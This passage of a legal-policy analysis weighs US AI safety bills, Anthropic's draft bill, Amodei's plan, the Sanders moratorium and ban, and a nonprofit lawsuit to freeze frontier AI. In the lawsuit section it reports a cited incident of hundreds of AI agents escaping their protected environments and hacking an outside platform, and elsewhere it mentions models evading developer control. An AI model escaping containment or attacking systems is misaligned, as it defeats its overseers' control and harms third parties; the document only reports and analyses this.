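Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block the release of some models, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, and by the end of that month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

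How the draft would fare in court depends on wording the senators have not settled. If the government could block any model it judged "unsafe", the bill would resemble the hypothetical "safe" clause and raise the same problems of delegation and discretion. A list of harms like the FRONTIER Act's would solve most of those problems. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. A demand for test records would raise few objections, but a demand for a company's opinion of its models' dangers could lead to a compelled-speech claim.

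Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained and published it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

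The department could not issue the order itself. It would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). This is close to ideal for a developer with a free-speech claim, because the government must make its case in court before it can stop the developer, much as *Freedman* requires when a censor wants to keep blocking a film.

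The draft may protect developers too much. The judge must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim cites an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Judges normally weigh the public interest on both sides before granting an injunction, but Anthropic's lawyers could argue that Congress deliberately listed only the harms of blocking the model. The Constitution does not require this much protection against an order that limits computation or internal use. The draft has no named sponsor yet, and after the criticism Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state law.

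### Amodei's plan and the bills for a ban

In November, a month after the leak, Amodei went further than the company's draft in an essay. The plan he outlined, which is not a bill, includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

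The wait should be among the easiest restrictions to defend. It concerns what a company does with its own model on its own premises, so no reader or customer loses anything, and a court would probably treat it as regulation of an industrial process. At 60 to 90 days, it is also far shorter than the moratorium in *Tahoe-Sierra*. The phrase "much stronger" is harder to put into law. Congress would need a test that a company could apply in advance, and would have to decide whether an engineer who asks the new model to fix one bug has used it to build the next model. Placing evaluators at a company permanently could give it a physical takings claim, because the inspections that *Cedar Point* approved were conditions of a permit, and this plan might not involve a permit.

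Senator Sanders's two bills go furthest. His data center moratorium would face little trouble under the First Amendment, since it restricts buildings and equipment, and Congress clearly has power over such a large interstate industry. But the moratorium would end only when further laws pass. An owner with a half-finished building could argue that a halt of two or three years deserved the "special skepticism" mentioned in *Tahoe-Sierra* for moratoriums longer than a year.

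The proposed ban on superintelligence, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, is harder to defend because it covers systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, and a developer has no settled way to tell before training whether a system will do so. If the penalties were criminal, Acme could argue that the law failed to give it fair warning. It could also argue that a permanent ban went much further than the danger required. The ban would be easier to defend if it named measurable capabilities and stopped applying to any developer that met stated safety conditions. Congress has passed neither of the Sanders bills.

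| Proposal | Source of power | Clarity of standard | Speech risk | Speed of review | Takings risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Express grant to the Secretary of Commerce | Good, though "imminent" adds little | Moderate; higher for published weights | Hearing decision within 40 days; court after a final order | Low; rises with repeated renewals |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Express grant to the Secretary of Homeland Security | Poor for "loss of control" | Low for shutdowns; high for suspending users | Reply in five days; court at once, with no deadline | Low at first; orders have no end date |
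| Senate draft | New statute, still under negotiation | Unknown | Depends on the grounds for blocking | Federal court; timing unknown | Depends on how long a block lasts |
| Anthropic's draft | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | Good | Low | A judge decides before any block | Low |
| Amodei's plan | New statute; no text yet | "Much stronger" needs a definition | Low for the wait; higher for blocking training | Depends on the statute | Low for the wait; some for resident evaluators |
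| Data center moratorium | Direct ban by Congress | Depends on the definition of an AI data center | Low | Ordinary lawsuit | Substantial if it lasts for years |
| Superintelligence ban | Direct ban by Congress, with a new agency | Poor | High | Ordinary lawsuit | Highest of the seven |

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in California state court in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop frontier development without waiting for Congress. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

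Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July, in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another organization's online platform. Such an incident would meet the Kill Switch Act's trigger unless it counted as structured testing. The complaint then cites the defendants' own statements against them. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

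The claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts stop them by injunction. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five practices as unlawful, among them developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No defendant had responded by November 13, and no court had ruled.

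The companies will probably argue first that developing frontier AI is not "unlawful". Under that part of the statute, plaintiffs normally have to show that a practice breaks some other law, and no law forbids training a powerful model. The nonprofits have a better claim about particular hacking incidents, since hacking is illegal, but those incidents would more readily justify an order to contain the agents than an order to stop all development. A practice can also be "unfair" without breaking another law, but the companies would answer that California's legislature already considered frontier AI and chose, in SB 53, to require safety disclosures instead of a halt.

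The companies would also dispute the nonprofits' right to sue. Since 2004, the statute has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' group meet that requirement by showing it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits could make the same argument. The companies may then argue that a trial judge should not set national AI policy, and that the statute does not reach training runs in other states. The last argument is weaker for companies that make their decisions at headquarters in California.

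If the judge got past all this, the First Amendment would apply even though the plaintiffs are private groups, because a court order is government action. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), a real estate broker had obtained an injunction against a neighborhood group handing out leaflets that criticized him. The Supreme Court struck down the injunction as a prior restraint.

A freeze on training would not clearly be a prior restraint. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), which concerned protests outside a Florida abortion clinic, the Supreme Court said that an injunction is not automatically a prior restraint because it limits speech. But the Court held content-neutral injunctions to a stricter test than content-neutral statutes. Such an injunction must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest, because a judge's order against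 named parties is more open to abuse than a general rule. So if training is partly speech, a court order freezing it would be harder to defend than an identical pause passed by Congress, especially if the order stopped five companies while their competitors continued.

An order barring developers from publishing weights or releasing a finished model would be much closer to a classic prior restraint. It would also resemble the order in *Near v. Minnesota* in that it would ban future models because of what earlier ones had done.

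The bills in Congress would affect the suit differently. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act binds only federal officials, and the bill preserves state laws of general application, which probably include the Unfair Competition Law. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so it could end a case in which Anthropic is a defendant.
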